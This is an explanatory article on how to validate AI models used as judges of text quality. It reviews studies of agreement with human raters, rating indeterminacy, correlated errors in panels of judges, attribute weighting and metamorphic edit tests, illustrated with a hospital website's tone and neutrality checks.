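| No commentary outside the story | 97.6% | 95.7% |
| Coherence | 97.0% | 92.7% |
| Following the prompt | 92.3% | 90.4% |
| Style | 89.3% | 91.7% |
| Tone | 84.6% | 81.7% |
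| Genre | 80.6% | 82.7% |

On style and genre, the judge agreed with human raters more than the raters agreed with each other. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos compared the judge with an aggregate of the human labels, which smooths out individual differences, and they say this may have raised the judge's figures on the more subjective properties. With only 100 stories, a gap of two points could also be due to chance.

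The judge did worse than people on tone even with this advantage. Comparing it with individual raters would probably have widened the gap. The overall averages hide the judge's weaker result on tone because they cover more straightforward properties than subjective ones. All the figures are raw agreement, so some of the agreement on tone is due to chance, and more of it is if one tone was much more common than the others.

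To compare the judge and human raters on the same basis, a tester can measure the judge against individual raters, or check how well one rater matches the majority of the others.

### Similar scores, different hard cases

A good average can also hide where a judge goes wrong. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) asked whether people and models have trouble with the same texts. They used 1,600 summaries from SummEval, which three experts and five crowd workers had rated for coherence, factual consistency with the source article, fluency and relevance. They then had 17 small and medium-sized open models rate the same summaries.

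Raters differ in strictness, and it is harder to score well on some criteria than on others. Cong and colleagues separated these influences with a statistical model that treats each rating as a series of steps up the scale:

log-odds of the higher of two neighbouring scores = quality of the summary − strictness of the rater − severity of the criterion − difficulty of that step

The model then predicts the score each rater should give each summary. If it predicts a 4 from three raters and they give 2, 4 and 5, the predictions are off by 2, 0 and 1, or by 1 on average. Cong and colleagues call this average the residual hardness of the item. It is high when raters disagree in ways that their general strictness can't explain.

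The models' estimates of quality had a correlation of 0.37 with people's, but for residual hardness on each criterion the correlation was only 0.15. By the study's cutoff, 75% of the summaries were hard for models on factual consistency, compared with 51% for people. On coherence, 35% were hard for models and 57% for people.

The coherence result matters more for tone and clarity. People differed about coherence in ways the statistical model couldn't predict, while the language models' ratings were much more orderly. Someone looking only at the models' ratings would conclude that coherence was easy to judge.

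When Cong and colleagues kept only the seven larger models and the three experts, the rank correlation for quality rose to 0.69, but the correlation for hardness was still only 0.09. This may be partly because three raters give a very noisy estimate of how hard any one summary is. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, so today's leading models may well be better at judging factual consistency. Even so, the manager shouldn't assume that readers agree on the sentences where the judge seems steady.

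### When a form allows only one answer

All these comparisons treat a rater's label as a full record of the rater's judgment. But the nurse might think "neutral" is the best label for the clinic sentence and still accept "not neutral" as reasonable, which a form that allows only one of the two labels doesn't record.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for validating judges when a question can have more than one reasonable answer. Raters can either pick one answer, which is called forced choice, or select all the answers they consider reasonable, which together are called a response set. For a yes-or-no question about neutrality, the possible response sets are only "neutral", only "not neutral", or both.

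They connect the two kinds of data with a short equation:

O = Fθ

Here θ (theta) lists the share of raters who hold each response set. F contains the probability that a rater with a given set picks each answer when the form allows only one. O is the result, the share of raters who pick each answer. For neutrality, the equation becomes:

share picking "neutral" = share accepting only "neutral" + f × share accepting both

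The number f is the probability that someone who accepts both answers ticks "neutral".

Suppose the hospital shows the clinic sentence to two panels of 100 people. In the divided panel, some people accept only one answer and the rest accept only the other. In the flexible panel, most people accept either answer, and half of those tick "neutral" when they have to choose.

| | Divided panel | Flexible panel |
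|---|---|---|
| Accept only "neutral" | 60 | 20 |
| Accept only "not neutral" | 40 | 0 |
| Accept both | 0 | 80 |
| Tick "neutral" on a forced-choice form | 60 | 20 + 0.5 × 80 = 60 |
| Tick "not neutral" on a forced-choice form | 40 | 0 + 0.5 × 80 = 40 |
| Consider "not neutral" reasonable | 40 | 80 |

The two panels give identical forced-choice results but have very different views. A judge that answers "neutral" contradicts 40 people on the divided panel and nobody on the flexible one. If the hospital's policy is to rewrite any sentence that at least half of readers could reasonably call promotional, it should keep this sentence based on the divided panel's views and rewrite it based on the flexible panel's.

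A larger sample wouldn't help, since a thousand people in the same proportions would also split 60 to 40. Guerdan and colleagues prove more generally that, even if raters make no mistakes, forced-choice ratings can't reveal the response sets unless the form has a separate option for each possible set. One way to fix a yes-or-no form is to add "maybe" and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

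Guerdan and colleagues' fuller equation, O = F(Eθ), also covers careless mistakes. E contains the probability that a rater records a different response set from the one they would give when paying attention. In their simulations, mistakes affected the choice of judge less than F did. Human mistakes tend to lower every judge's score together, so they often leave the ranking unchanged, but F can differ from one judge to another.

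### How the usual test can pick the wrong judge

When two answers both seem reasonable, people and language models may favor different ones. Suppose the hospital uses the flexible panel to choose between two judges. It runs each judge many times on the clinic sentence, sometimes asking for one answer and sometimes for every reasonable answer.

The cautious judge lists both answers as reasonable in 80% of runs and only "neutral" in the other 20%, just like the panel. But when it has to pick one, it always picks "not neutral" if it finds both reasonable, so it gives that answer 80% of the time. The decisive judge lists only "neutral" in 60% of runs and only "not neutral" in the other 40%, and its forced choices split the same way.

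The panel's majority label is "neutral". The usual test compares that label with each judge's most common answer, so the decisive judge counts as right and the cautious judge as wrong. Comparing the full spread of forced choices also favors the decisive judge, because its 60–40 split matches the panel's exactly.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing response sets. For each answer, the tester takes the share of people who consider it reasonable and the share of the judge's runs that list it as reasonable. The measure is the mean squared error:

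error = average of (judge's share − people's share)²

On the flexible panel, everyone considers "neutral" reasonable and 80% consider "not neutral" reasonable. The cautious judge has the same shares, so its error is 0. The decisive judge's shares are 60% and 40%, so its error is (0.4² + 0.4²) ÷ 2 = 0.16. The cautious judge now ranks above the decisive one, which reverses the earlier ranking.

The shares can add up to more than 100%, because one person can accept several answers. Guerdan and colleagues let whoever runs the evaluation, here the hospital, decide how large a share should trigger a rewrite. They then check whether the judge and the human raters lead to the same decision about each text, and whether the judge overestimates or underestimates how common the property is.

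### What the experiments found

The final paper tests the method on 11 real rating tasks with 9 commercial language models. Judges chosen by the usual forced-choice methods performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets. That figure is the worst case, so the gap is often smaller.

A case study in the first version of the paper shows how such a loss can arise. It used five models and Civil Comments, a collection of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The data combined "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one answer, so nobody could tell how many of the raters who gave that answer would also have accepted "toxic". Guerdan and colleagues tried several assumptions about that proportion.

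If none of those raters would have accepted "toxic", Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the best judge for deciding which comments to remove. It matched people on 61% of decisions, compared with 6% for Mistral Small. If 30% would have accepted it, Mistral Small matched people on 84% of decisions and Claude Sonnet 3.5 on 55%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had the highest score on the usual agreement measure in both cases, because that measure used the same forced-choice data.

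The toxicity estimate was just as sensitive. Raising the assumed proportion from 0 to 5% doubled the share of comments that counted as toxic. A hospital could have the same trouble estimating what share of its pages are promotional, because the answer would depend on how many raters ticked "neutral" while thinking that either label was acceptable.

The 30% was an assumption too, and the choice of winning model depends on it. Guerdan and colleagues argue that it is plausible because the two models closest to the human ratings gave 32% and 44% when asked for response sets. This is weak support because it uses the judges' behaviour to estimate what people think. The case study shows that the usual test can pick the wrong judge, but not how often it does.

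In simulations, three ratings per item led to much better choices of judge than one. A form with an option for every response set did as well with one rating per item as an ordinary forced-choice form did with three. For a small organisation, rewriting the form may be cheaper than recruiting more raters.

### The extra work, and whose ratings to collect

Asking for response sets can take more effort. According to the guide published with the paper's software on the first author's GitHub account, lguerdan, raters may find response sets easier on yes-or-no questions, because they don't have to agonise over a single answer, but slower when there are many options. The guide adds that more research is needed. On the clinic sentence's five-point scale, a rater would have to consider each of the five scores.

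Testers who already have forced-choice ratings can still use them. The guide suggests collecting both forced-choice and response-set ratings for about 100 items and using them to estimate how the two relate. If that isn't possible, it recommends comparing the full spread of people's answers with the judge's, using Jensen-Shannon divergence. This keeps information that a majority vote discards, but it still can't distinguish the divided panel from the flexible one.

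Response sets also describe only the people who filled in the form. If the hospital recruits only nurses, it will learn which labels nurses consider reasonable, and a low error will mean that the judge agrees with nurses. Patients might accept different labels, and the method gives no reason to prefer either group's reading.

A judge's score can depend heavily on which people it is compared with. For the same seven larger models and the same summaries, Cong and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.41 with the quality estimates from all eight people, and 0.69 with those from the three experts alone. The experts may have been more careful than the crowd workers, in which case 0.69 is the better estimate of the models' ability. But the two groups may have wanted different things from a summary, in which case each figure is correct for its own group. To know which score matters for a leaflet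 about knee surgery, the hospital would have to decide whether it wants a judge that rates like its editors or like its patients.

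## What agreement among several language models shows

The hospital's web manager might ask several language models instead of one and trust any verdict they share. Many developers do this. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) describes an influential version called PoLL, which replaced a single large judge with a panel of smaller, varied models and did better on six datasets.

The case for using a panel of models rests on a result about juries. The Marquis de Condorcet argued in 1785 that if voters are right more often than not and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the panel grows. On a yes-or-no question, three independent judges that are each right 80% of the time would reach the correct majority verdict 90% of the time, and nine would do so 98% of the time. But if all nine make the same mistakes, the panel is still right only 80% of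 the time.

### How many separate opinions a panel contains

Kohli gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their majority label as correct. If the judges had made mistakes independently, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time, but it was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than the best single judge (71.8%).

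A formula from survey statistics converts this overlap into a number of votes:

effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation between their errors)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes (9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391)). At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6.

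Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they seemed. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on about 9% of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings that differ from the most common human label, since many of the pairs were ambiguous. Ambiguity can't explain all of them, because the panel still had only 2.7 effective votes on pairs where at least 80% of people gave the same label. People's errors also overlap, but less. Kohli estimated that ten people would give 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, depending on the dataset.

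The errors of more accurate models can overlap even more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two chatbot answers in 400 pairs with known labels. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three models provided only 1.4 effective votes. Effective votes measure how redundant a panel's votes are, so a panel with more of them can still be less accurate. The majority vote of these three models was right on 93.3% of pairs, while a mixed panel of eleven stronger and weaker models had 3.8 effective votes and was right on 91.5%.

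The overlap also means that ten judges voting on 100 pages give the manager 1,000 votes but not 1,000 independent observations. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' samples, a significance test that counted every vote separately found a difference between two systems, but a test that counted each pair of answers once did not.

### Why judges make the same mistakes

Language models may agree because they were trained in similar ways. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made similar errors when forecasting events. It suggests this could be because the models learn from much of the same public internet text, their developers train them further on human feedback that may reward similar habits, and they have similar architectures.

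Any of these could affect judgments of tone. If several models learned from the same press releases, in which hospitals routinely call themselves "pioneering", they might all treat the word as ordinary description. Training feedback from people who like enthusiastic prose would push every model further in the same direction.

This explanation is plausible, but nobody has shown how much of the overlap it accounts for. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed more often on wrong answers when they came from the same company or had the same architecture, and also when they were more accurate. But in Kohli's study, the two judges in each of the three pairs with the most similar errors came from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found that shared errors persisted across model families, prompt styles and random training seeds. They slightly reduced the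 overlap by giving small models extra training on preference judgments, but they say their experiments don't identify what causes the overlap.

Choosing judges from different companies therefore does not guarantee independent judgments. The manager would have to measure the overlap, which requires a set of texts with trusted labels.

### Judges that agree with each other more than with people

When a question has an accepted answer, researchers can count the errors that models share. For tone or naturalness, they can instead compare how closely models agree with each other, how closely people agree with each other, and how closely models agree with people.

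Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, did this with 42 judges and two collections of chatbot answers in Indian languages. One collection covers health advice. The other covers health, finance and everyday life in eight languages, and three people rated every answer separately. These are the average correlations for the second collection:

| Criterion | Judge with judge | Person with person | Judge with person |
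|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

Linguistic acceptability, or whether an answer sounds grammatical and natural to a native speaker, is the closest of these criteria to tone and clarity. The model judges agreed with each other on it as much as people did, but they agreed with people much less than with each other. Someone who saw only the first column might conclude that the judges were as good as a human panel.

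A short calculation shows why the third column matters. Suppose judges and people were all rating the same underlying property, and differed only through independent random error. The correlation between a judge and a person should then be about

√(judge-with-judge correlation × person-with-person correlation) = √(0.356 × 0.357) ≈ 0.36

The actual figure was 0.207, so the judges must have shared something that the people did not, or the reverse.

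Task quality means whether an answer meets requirements that a rater can check. On this criterion, the correlation between judges and people was 88% of the correlation between people, compared with 58% for linguistic acceptability. Judges do better on task quality, but it is the only checkable criterion in the study. Mukherjee and colleagues class hallucinations as subjective, but a rater can presumably check at least some unsupported claims, so the line between checkable and subjective criteria is not sharp.

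The table also covers only five of the 42 judges, because the others rated only the health-advice collection. On that collection, judges again agreed with each other more than with people. When they chose the better of two answers, their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.445 with each other and 0.128 with people. But the published data merge the human raters into a single pool, so nobody can tell whether people agreed with each other any better.

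The gap varied greatly by language. In Bengali, the correlation between judges was 0.227 higher than the correlation between judges and people. In Telugu, it was only 0.005 higher.

### Comparing judges and people with the same reference

An average of several people's ratings, like a majority vote, is easier to match than one person's rating. Using the average of all three raters raises the judges' correlation on task quality from 0.418 to 0.519. The correlation between individual people is 0.474, so the judges would appear to do better than the human raters.

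Mukherjee and colleagues avoid this with a matched reference. Like Calderon and colleagues, they set each rater aside in turn and compare both that person and the judge with the others. In their version, they average the other two people's ratings, which for the clinic sentence would be 3.5 with the teacher set aside. They then correlate the person's ratings and the judge's ratings with these averages across all the texts.

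The matched reference also provides a fair way to test panels. The paper reports its results as angles, and the cosine of each angle gives the equivalent correlation:

| Criterion | One judge | Average of two | Average of five | Estimated limit | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
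| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Averaging helped on every criterion. On task quality, two judges were enough to do better than one person. On the other two criteria, five judges closed most of the gap, but even an unlimited number of similar judges was estimated to stay slightly below one person's figure.

Averaging stops helping because it removes only the errors that differ from judge to judge. Combining the scores of an unusually strict judge and an unusually lenient one gives a more moderate score, but if every judge gives a high score to a stiff phrase that native speakers would never use, the average will be high too.

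The remaining gap is small, especially for hallucinations, and the limit is an extrapolation from five judges. But comparing an average of several judges with a single person favours the panel, since an average of several people would probably follow the reference more closely too.

Mukherjee and colleagues also tried to improve three open models by training them further on human ratings of health advice. The models then used more of the scale, but the pattern of their scores barely moved closer to people's. Putting a few human-rated examples in the prompt worked better for one model, Sarvam-M, but its correlation with people's ratings rose only from 0.11 to 0.18, which is still low.

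### Separating what a judge notices from what it values

The correlations don't show why judges and people differ. A judge might miss that a leaflet sounds cold, or detect it but give it little weight.

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to separate these two steps, which they call perception and prioritization. They collected 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets and asked 21 judges which answer in each pair was better. Separately, they asked which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, warmth and detail. They asked each attribute question twice, swapping the order of the answers, which took 182.7 million model calls in total.

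In one example, 19 judges compared two answers about home workouts. Eight preferred answer A and eleven preferred B. Yet all 19 rated B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight rated A more insightful. The judges seem to have identified the same qualities but weighted them differently.

Across the whole collection, when two judges preferred different answers, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons that Cao and colleagues counted. Random guessing would give 50%. This excludes two small models that usually picked whichever answer came second.

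The 85.9% agreement depends heavily on which comparisons count. An attribute comparison counted only if each judge gave the same verdict in both orders, which happened for about 22% of possible comparisons. With just one order, agreement fell to 69.5%. On the same pairs of answers, judges using one order agreed no more often about attributes (76.5%) than about the overall winner (76.7%). The judges gave their overall verdicts only once, so the main result compares filtered attribute judgments with unfiltered overall ones.

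Discarding verdicts that change with the order of the answers is defensible, because they are poor evidence about the answers. But the agreement then applies to the clearest differences. When "no clear difference" also counts as a verdict, judges agree less about attributes than about which answer wins.

The average also hides large differences between attributes. These are some of the results when two judges preferred different answers:

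| Attribute | Agreement | Share of comparisons counted |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 96.2% | 52% |
| Warmth | 89.5% | 16% |
| Formality | 86.8% | 22% |
| Neutrality | 77.7% | 5% |
| Respectfulness | 72.4% | 12% |
| Clarity | 71.9% | 30% |
| Readability | 71.2% | 30% |

Judges nearly always agree about which answer is wordier, and usually about which is warmer or more formal. They agree much less about clarity and readability, even after the filtering. The neutrality figure covers only a twentieth of the comparisons, partly because judges seldom found a difference in neutrality between the two answers. Few differences are to be expected in a collection that includes questions about workouts and pancakes, but their rarity makes the figure weak evidence about news articles or hospital websites.

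The researchers also ran a small human study with seven raters and 23 chosen cases. On the 21 cases where models had disagreed, people agreed on 92.8% of attribute comparisons but only 57.6% of overall choices. Raters gave their overall preference first, then compared only two or three selected attributes per case. The study shows that people can agree about attributes while disagreeing about the winner, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

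### Changing the weights

To estimate what each judge values, Cao and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for predicting a choice between two options:

probability of preferring A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …))

Each d is 1 if the judge finds more of an attribute in A, −1 if it finds more in B, and 0 if it gives no consistent answer. Each w is the weight of that attribute, and b allows for a general lean towards A or B.

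Suppose leaflet A is warmer and leaflet B is clearer. A judge that gives warmth a weight of 1.5 and clarity a weight of 0.5 gets a total of 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, and has a 73% chance of preferring A. If the weights are swapped, the total is −1 and the chance falls to 27%, even though the judge detects the same differences.

Each judge's weights were very similar when estimated from separate halves of the data, but they varied considerably between judges. Gemma-3-27B, for instance, gave empathy more weight than correctness. The weights summarise a judge's choices and don't describe the calculation inside the model.

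The researchers then kept each judge's attribute judgments and chose new weights to match the labels supplied with each dataset. Average agreement with those labels on new pairs rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and every judge improved. With only 256 labelled pairs from each dataset, reweighting improved Qwen3.5-9B from 66.7% to 70.8%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same number left it at 66.4%.

These labels come from human raters, other AI models or benchmark designers, so they don't all represent what people prefer. What counts as the better answer also varies. Choosing the wordier answer matches the label 79% of the time in one dataset, Nectar, but only 27% in another, PPE Best-of-K. A hospital could use the method to match its patients' preferences, but it would need labels from patients.

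### Whether the two studies conflict

Mukherjee and colleagues found that judges share a standard that differs from people's, while Cao and colleagues found that judges have different priorities from one another. Both can be true, because judges could share some priorities that people lack and still disagree about others. A correlation of 0.356 between judges is low enough to allow considerable individual differences. The judges' weights in *JudgeProfile* had an average correlation of 0.61, so they differed but had much in common.

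Some of the evidence across the studies fits a single explanation, that models detect the same nameable features as people but weigh them differently. In the health-advice collection, model judges favored medically complete answers, while people gave more weight to whether the advice was affordable and reassuring. The gains from reweighting also suggest that part of the models' disagreement with reference labels comes from weighting features wrongly.

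However, neither study shows that models and people notice the same features. The figures in *JudgeProfile* measure agreement among models and among people, but not between the two groups. Models could agree that one leaflet is clearer while people agree on a different one.

Better agreement with patients after reweighting doesn't prove that the attribute judgments were right. If a judge mistakes length for clarity, reducing the weight on its clarity verdicts would bring its choices closer to those of patients, even though those verdicts would still be wrong.

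The results for linguistic acceptability are harder to reconcile with the combined explanation, because judges scored one named property instead of choosing an overall winner and still differed from people. But naturalness may itself be a mixture of grammar, word choice and idiom, which judges and people may weigh differently. Mukherjee and colleagues say their data can't show whether judges miss what people care about or notice it and give it too little weight.

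The explanation is most plausible for features such as length, warmth and formality, on which models agree closely. It has much less support for clarity, on which the models often disagree. A direct test would be to show patients and models the same pairs of leaflets and ask them which is warmer, which is clearer and which they prefer. If patients and models agreed about warmth and clarity but preferred different leaflets, a difference in how much weight they give each quality would be a good explanation.

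### Estimating a judge's reliability without human ratings

Some statistical methods try to identify the better judges from the judges' verdicts alone. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, adapt the Bradley-Terry model to rank chatbots by their answers. They multiply the difference in strength between two chatbots by a number, γ (gamma), for each judge:

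probability that a judge prefers A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−γ(strength of A − strength of B))

When γ is 1, this is the ordinary model. In one experiment, γ was about 3.5 for a Kimi model and about 0.05 for a DeepSeek model. If A had a lead of 2, the Kimi model would choose A more than 99% of the time and the DeepSeek model only 52% of the time, so the method gives much less weight to the DeepSeek model's judgments.

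The weighted ranking had a rank correlation of 0.996 with the ranking from human votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote for the chatbot answers they prefer. The correlation was 0.970 when all judges counted equally.

But the method assumes that judges make independent errors after accounting for the chatbots' strengths and each judge's γ. Xu and colleagues also caution that γ measures how closely a judge follows the ranking the method has learned, not whether the judge is objectively correct. If most of a panel scores promotional language highly, the method may rank the most promotional chatbots highest and give little weight to the one judge that scores such language lower.

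An older method, Dawid-Skene, estimates each judge's error rates from patterns of agreement. On Kohli's main dataset, it reduced the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7%.

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) allows for shared biases by splitting the judges' scores into several underlying factors. One factor might represent quality and another a liking for long answers. The method reduced errors by up to 26.8% across 12 benchmarks. Without human ratings to identify the quality factor, though, the method by default picks the one that explains the most shared variation in the scores.

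Assuming that the judges' strongest shared factor represents quality is riskier for subjective criteria. In Mukherjee and colleagues' data, that factor correlated at about 0.67 with human ratings of task quality, but only about 0.42 with those of linguistic acceptability and hallucinations. When the assumption is doubtful, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated examples to identify the quality factor.

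## Editing a text to see whether the verdict changes

The newspaper editor, the nurse and the teacher rated the clinic sentence 2, 5 and 4 for neutrality, and nobody can show that one of those ratings is correct. But all three would probably agree that changing "a pioneering centre" to "a magnificent, pioneering centre" makes the sentence less neutral, and that changing "knee surgery" to "surgery on the knee" doesn't affect its neutrality. The hospital's web manager can therefore test an LLM judge without a gold label for the original sentence, by making each edit separately and checking whether the judge's rating falls after the first and stays the same after the second.

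Software testers have used this idea, called metamorphic testing, since 1998. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) explains that a tester often doesn't know the right output for an input, but does know how the output should change when the input changes. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues applied the idea to programs that label text as positive or negative. Google's program changed its answer in 20.8% of cases when they swapped one place name for another. In 34.6% of cases, it rated a tweet as more positive after they added a negative phrase such as "You are lame."

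### Invariance and sensitivity

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, summarise a judge's behaviour with two numbers:

S (invariance) = share of edits that should not change the verdict after which it stays the same

R (sensitivity) = share of edits that should change the verdict after which it does change

Suppose the manager makes 40 harmless edits and 40 edits that add praise. If the judge keeps its verdict after 38 of the harmless edits and changes it after 12 of those that add praise, S is 38/40 = 0.95 and R is 12/40 = 0.30.

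Neither S nor R means much alone. A judge that calls every sentence neutral never changes its verdict, so its S is 1 but its R is 0. Like a thermometer stuck at 21 degrees, it is reliable but not valid. A judge that changes its verdict after every edit, even a new comma, has an R of 1 and an S of 0. Averaging S and R doesn't reveal either problem, because both judges get 0.5.

A judge that ignores the text and changes its verdict at random 30% of the time has an S of 0.7 and an R of 0.3. S and R add up to 1 for any judge of this kind, so the total has to be clearly above 1 before the manager can conclude that the judge responds to what the edits mean.

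The cutoff for "neutral" also affects the scores. If the manager counts both 4 and 5 as neutral, a drop from 5 to 4 doesn't change the verdict, which tends to raise invariance (S) and lower sensitivity (R). Chen and colleagues therefore compare judges' sensitivity only at similar levels of invariance.

### Seven judges and exaggerated scientific claims

Chen and colleagues tested overclaiming rather than tone or neutrality. A scientific statement overclaims when it is stronger than its evidence supports. This is close to the nurse's idea that a neutral sentence is no stronger than the facts, but it has little to do with the editor's objection to praise.

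One language model made a single edit to each sentence, and a model from another family checked that the facts had stayed the same. Three annotators then read each pair of sentences alongside the evidence, without knowing which had been edited, and decided which one, if either, claimed too much. Chen and colleagues used a type of edit only if the annotators agreed with one another at least 75% of the time, and kept an individual edit only if most annotators saw the intended effect. This left 342 of the 478 pairs.

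They then gave these pairs to seven judges from seven developers. They report four domains but don't name them. On average, S was 0.945 and sensitivity (R) was 0.319, so the judges changed their verdicts after fewer than a third of the edits that should have changed them. Sensitivity ranged from 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

S is high partly because of the study's design. Chen and colleagues asked the judges for grades, chose cutoffs to turn the grades into verdicts, and reported results at cutoffs where S was at least 0.90. R is the informative figure because it shows how much the judges missed when allowed few false alarms. The judges did respond somewhat to meaning, changing their verdicts after 32% of the meaningful edits and about 5.5% of the harmless ones. Most of the seven judges were small or older models, and the best current models may be more sensitive.

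*MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap when three judges scored chatbot answers from MT-Bench. The judges changed their scores after 2–12% of edits that should have made no difference, and lowered them after 47–69% of edits that made an answer worse. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, had the steadiest scores and detected the fewest bad edits. The detection rates may be overstated. In the experiment the paper describes most fully, a one-point change on a ten-point scale didn't count as a change after a harmless edit, but any drop counted as a detection after a harmful one. A judge whose scores drift by a point would therefore look steady and still be credited with some detections.

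In the same study, Gemma 3 4B gave the right verdict on about 90% of answers to maths problems but detected only about 10% of the edits that damaged a good answer. A judge that passes nearly everything can get both results if most of the answers are correct, so high accuracy can reveal little about sensitivity to such edits.

### Broader claims and more confident claims

Chen and colleagues divide overclaiming into two kinds. A scope edit makes a claim cover more situations, and a strength edit makes it more confident about the same situations. Suppose a hospital page says, "The new dressing may reduce infections after knee surgery." Changing "knee surgery" to "surgery" is a scope edit, and changing "may reduce" to "reduces" is a strength edit.

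| Edit | Kind | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier ("some" to "all") | Scope | 0.445 |
| Extend the claim to a neighbouring field | Scope | 0.445 |
| Remove the conditions of the study | Strength | 0.379 |
| Present one observation as a general fact | Scope | 0.358 |
| Widen the population | Scope | 0.299 |
| Add an intensifier ("substantially") | Strength | 0.235 |
| Remove a hedge ("may") | Strength | 0.210 |

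Average sensitivity was 0.383 for scope edits and 0.262 for strength edits. All seven judges were more sensitive to scope, although for Llama 4 Scout the difference was only 0.003. Length doesn't seem to explain the gap, because the two kinds of edit changed sentence length by similar amounts.

The edits still don't divide cleanly into these groups. Judges detected the removal of a study's conditions more often than two of the scope edits, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that another grouping fits the results about as well. In their abstract, they also use the distinction to explain an earlier finding that asking a model to be accurate can make it overgeneralise more, but they did not run the experiment that would test this explanation.

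The results for individual edits may be more useful to the hospital than the averages. The judges most often missed added intensifiers and removed hedges, and both intensifiers and missing hedges are common in promotional writing. The manager would have to test whether judges also miss these edits when asked about neutrality.

### Why high agreement can hide low sensitivity

Chen and colleagues suggest that earlier tests missed this weakness partly because a program can predict many of the labels without using the meaning of the texts. They trained simple predictors on surface features such as length, punctuation and short strings of characters. The task was to pick which of two answers was labelled as better, so random guessing would be right half the time.

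| Label set | Correct from surface form alone |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench (human votes) | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |

Chen and colleagues put this at 55–67% of the labels in five public sets. The range covers only four of them, because the fifth, HelpSteer2, rates single answers instead of comparing pairs.

Controlling for length is hard. RewardBench limited the length of the better answers to stop judges from succeeding by choosing the longer one. As a result, choosing the shorter answer is right on 59.7% of pairs. Choosing by length came closest to chance on RM-Bench, which presents every pair in three styles.

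These figures weaken claims based on high agreement, but agreement still has some value. The best judges in Norman and colleagues' study agreed with people on about 85% of MT-Bench pairs, 35 points above chance. A predictor using only surface form gets about 17 of those points. On RewardBench, the best judges reached about 95%, far more than these surface features can explain. A tester should report the surface predictor's score next to the judge's, so readers can see how much of the agreement required any understanding.

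Surface form can also be part of what people value. Chen and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench's voters may have chosen largely by length, though they can't confirm it. The problem is bigger for tone, because exclamation marks and contractions do make a letter less formal, so a predictor that uses only surface features may do well on tone labels by using legitimate evidence.

### A set of edits for neutrality and tone

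The manager can build a small test of this kind from the hospital's own pages. Here is a passage to start from:

> Please call the Eastfield clinic if you cannot come on Monday. Most of its knee patients go home within two days.

Suppose hospital records support the second sentence. The manager makes one edit at a time and predicts its effect on the score under three separate criteria:

| Edit | Free of praise | No stronger than the facts | Friendly to patients |
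|---|---|---|---|
| "call" becomes "phone" | Same | Same | Same |
| "Eastfield clinic" becomes "superb Eastfield clinic" | Lower | Lower | Same |
| "Most of" becomes "All of" | Same | Lower | Same |
| The opening becomes "Patients unable to attend on Monday must notify the Eastfield clinic" | Same | Same | Lower |

The last edit changes the register, or level of formality. Chen and colleagues point out that this should not affect a verdict on overclaiming but may change a verdict on tone. The manager can therefore use the edit to test two properties of the judge. A lower score for praise would count against its invariance, and an unchanged score for friendliness would count against its sensitivity.

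Scoring an edited text on several criteria can reveal whether a judge gives every quality the same general mark. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, designed 18 kinds of edit, each meant to damage one quality of a text. To make a summary less simple, for example, they changed "buy a tablet" to "procure a tablet". Edits aimed at one quality also changed the scores for others, even when the judge was GPT-4, a leading model at the time. In *DETECT* (2025), a study of simplified German texts, models' scores for simplicity and for preserving meaning had a correlation above 0.8, compared with 0.25 for human raters.

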